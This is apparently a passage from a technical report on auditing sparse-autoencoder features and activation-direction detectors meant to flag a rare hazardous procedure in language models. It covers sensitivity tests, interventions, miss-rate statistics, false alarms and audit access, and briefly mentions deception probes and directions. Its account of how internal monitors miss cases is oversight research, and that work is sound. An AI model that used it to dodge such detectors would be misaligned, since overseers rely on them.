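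Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a standard set of artificial activations with 16,384 known features, including correlated features and hierarchies. Training an SAE on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. No SAE design they tested recovered every feature. The rarest features have a base rate of 1 in 2,000, so an auditor would have to lower the rates to learn about rare concepts. Artificial activations can test only the analyst's method, because they contain a direction for every concept by construction, and a language model may never have formed a direction for a given concept.

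### Testing for misses with generated text

Most audits will have to look for misses in an existing model. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this for SAE features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collected 15 snippets that activated a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten that also activated it.

They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as clearly interpretable, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Such a feature can look like a perfect detector if you read only the texts that activate it. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. This is a problem for rare concepts because they tend to get their own feature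 only in large SAEs.

A low score could also mean that the generated texts were poor imitations. The researchers checked this with a blinded test in which people rated how well a text matched a feature's known examples. The texts were a mix of real examples, texts from unrelated features, and generated texts that had failed to activate the feature.

| Texts that people rated | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
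| Real examples | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated texts that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| Texts for unrelated features | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

The failures were therefore mostly real misses. An audit of the hazardous direction should copy this check, with experts as the raters.

The design would need two changes. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. Together with a filter for features that need long contexts, this removed 79% of the sampled features in the largest SAEs, so the results provide little evidence about rare features. The method also imitates texts that the feature already detects, so a feature for one step of the procedure could score 100% and miss every other step. The auditor should instead generate variations on texts that experts have labelled,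 including texts that the detector missed.

### Intervening on the direction

An accurate detector may rely on information that the model never uses. To test the third claim in the list above, the auditor adds the direction to the activations, or removes it, and checks whether the model's answers about the procedure change. The auditor repeats the test with random directions of the same length, drawn with the activations' covariance, to see how much change to expect from any disturbance. The lengths need to match because a direction estimated from a small sample is too long.

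A successful intervention shows that later layers can respond to the direction. It does not show that the model uses this direction on ordinary inputs, where the activations may never move so far along it, or that it is the only such direction. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some weights fixed at random values or kept near them. On a test of editing facts through individual features, the restricted SAEs did just as well, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. However, features under the loosest restriction were far from purely random. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start.

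A failed intervention is just as ambiguous. *Dead Salmons* gives an example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still copies the input. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change it. An auditor who only removed A would wrongly conclude that A doesn't affect the output. Real models may contain many such copies, as the dozens of deception directions in Qwen suggest, so the auditor should both add and remove the direction, and try removing several directions together.

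### What 60 successes are worth

The detector missed none of the 60 test texts. If its true miss rate is m and the texts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

At 95% confidence, the detector could still miss one text in 20.

| Test result | Upper limit on the miss rate |
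| --- | --- |
| 0 misses in 60 | 4.9% |
| 1 miss in 60 | 7.7% |
| 0 misses in 299 | 1.0% |
| 0 misses in 60 similar texts, worth about 5 independent ones | 45% |

The last row assumes that results on any two texts correlate at 0.2, which could easily happen if one person wrote them all. The limits also apply only to texts like those in the test. If users ask about the procedure in ways the analyst didn't think of, the miss rate could be anything.

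False alarms are a bigger problem, as they were for the deception probe. Suppose one input in 100,000 concerns the procedure, and the detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 10 million inputs:

- 100 concern the procedure, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 do not, and it flags about 10,000 of them.

Only 95 of roughly 10,095 alarms are correct, or 0.9%. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, this detector has an AUROC of 0.9996, so a detector can have a nearly perfect AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. It could still work as a first filter, because it reduces 10 million inputs to about 10,000 for a slower and more accurate check.

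For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 105,000. Showing that rate with 95% confidence requires about 315,000 ordinary inputs with no false alarms. About three of those inputs would actually be about the procedure, so someone has to read every flagged text before counting it as an error.

Measuring how many cases the detector misses in real use is even harder. A random sample would need about 6 million inputs to contain 60 genuine cases, and experts would have to label every input. Checking only the inputs the detector flags takes less work but cannot reveal the cases it missed. Planted concepts and expert-written variations are therefore especially important for a rare hazard, even though neither reproduces real use exactly.

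### Cost and access

| Step | Access needed | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels, random directions, matched nulls, subsamples | Activations | Little, since the auditor can reuse stored activations |
| Untrained networks | The model's architecture | One run over the texts for each network |
| Interventions | Control of activations while the model runs | New answers for every direction |
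| Frequency counts | Training data | A large search |
| Planted concepts | Training data and training code | New training runs |
| False-alarm rate in use | Real user inputs | Expert labels |

The steps that need little compute could rule out many bad claims. Twenty untrained copies of a network are enough to reach p = 0.048, and *Dead Salmons* points out that several other nulls need no more compute than a single run of the model. Tests that involve retraining SAEs need more compute. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 20 random baselines would take ten days on one processor.

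An outside auditor can do the first three steps on any model with public weights, and the fourth only if the training data are public too. The auditor can do none of them on a closed model that returns only text. In either case, only the company that runs the service has access to real user inputs, and only the developer of one of the largest models can realistically plant concepts in it.

An audit could close part of this gap without the developer releasing the model. The auditor could write the test texts, keep their labels secret, and ask the developer to score each text with a detector fixed beforehand. The developer could do the same with detectors trained on shuffled copies of the training labels. The auditor would control the comparison, but would still have to trust that the scores came from the model in use.
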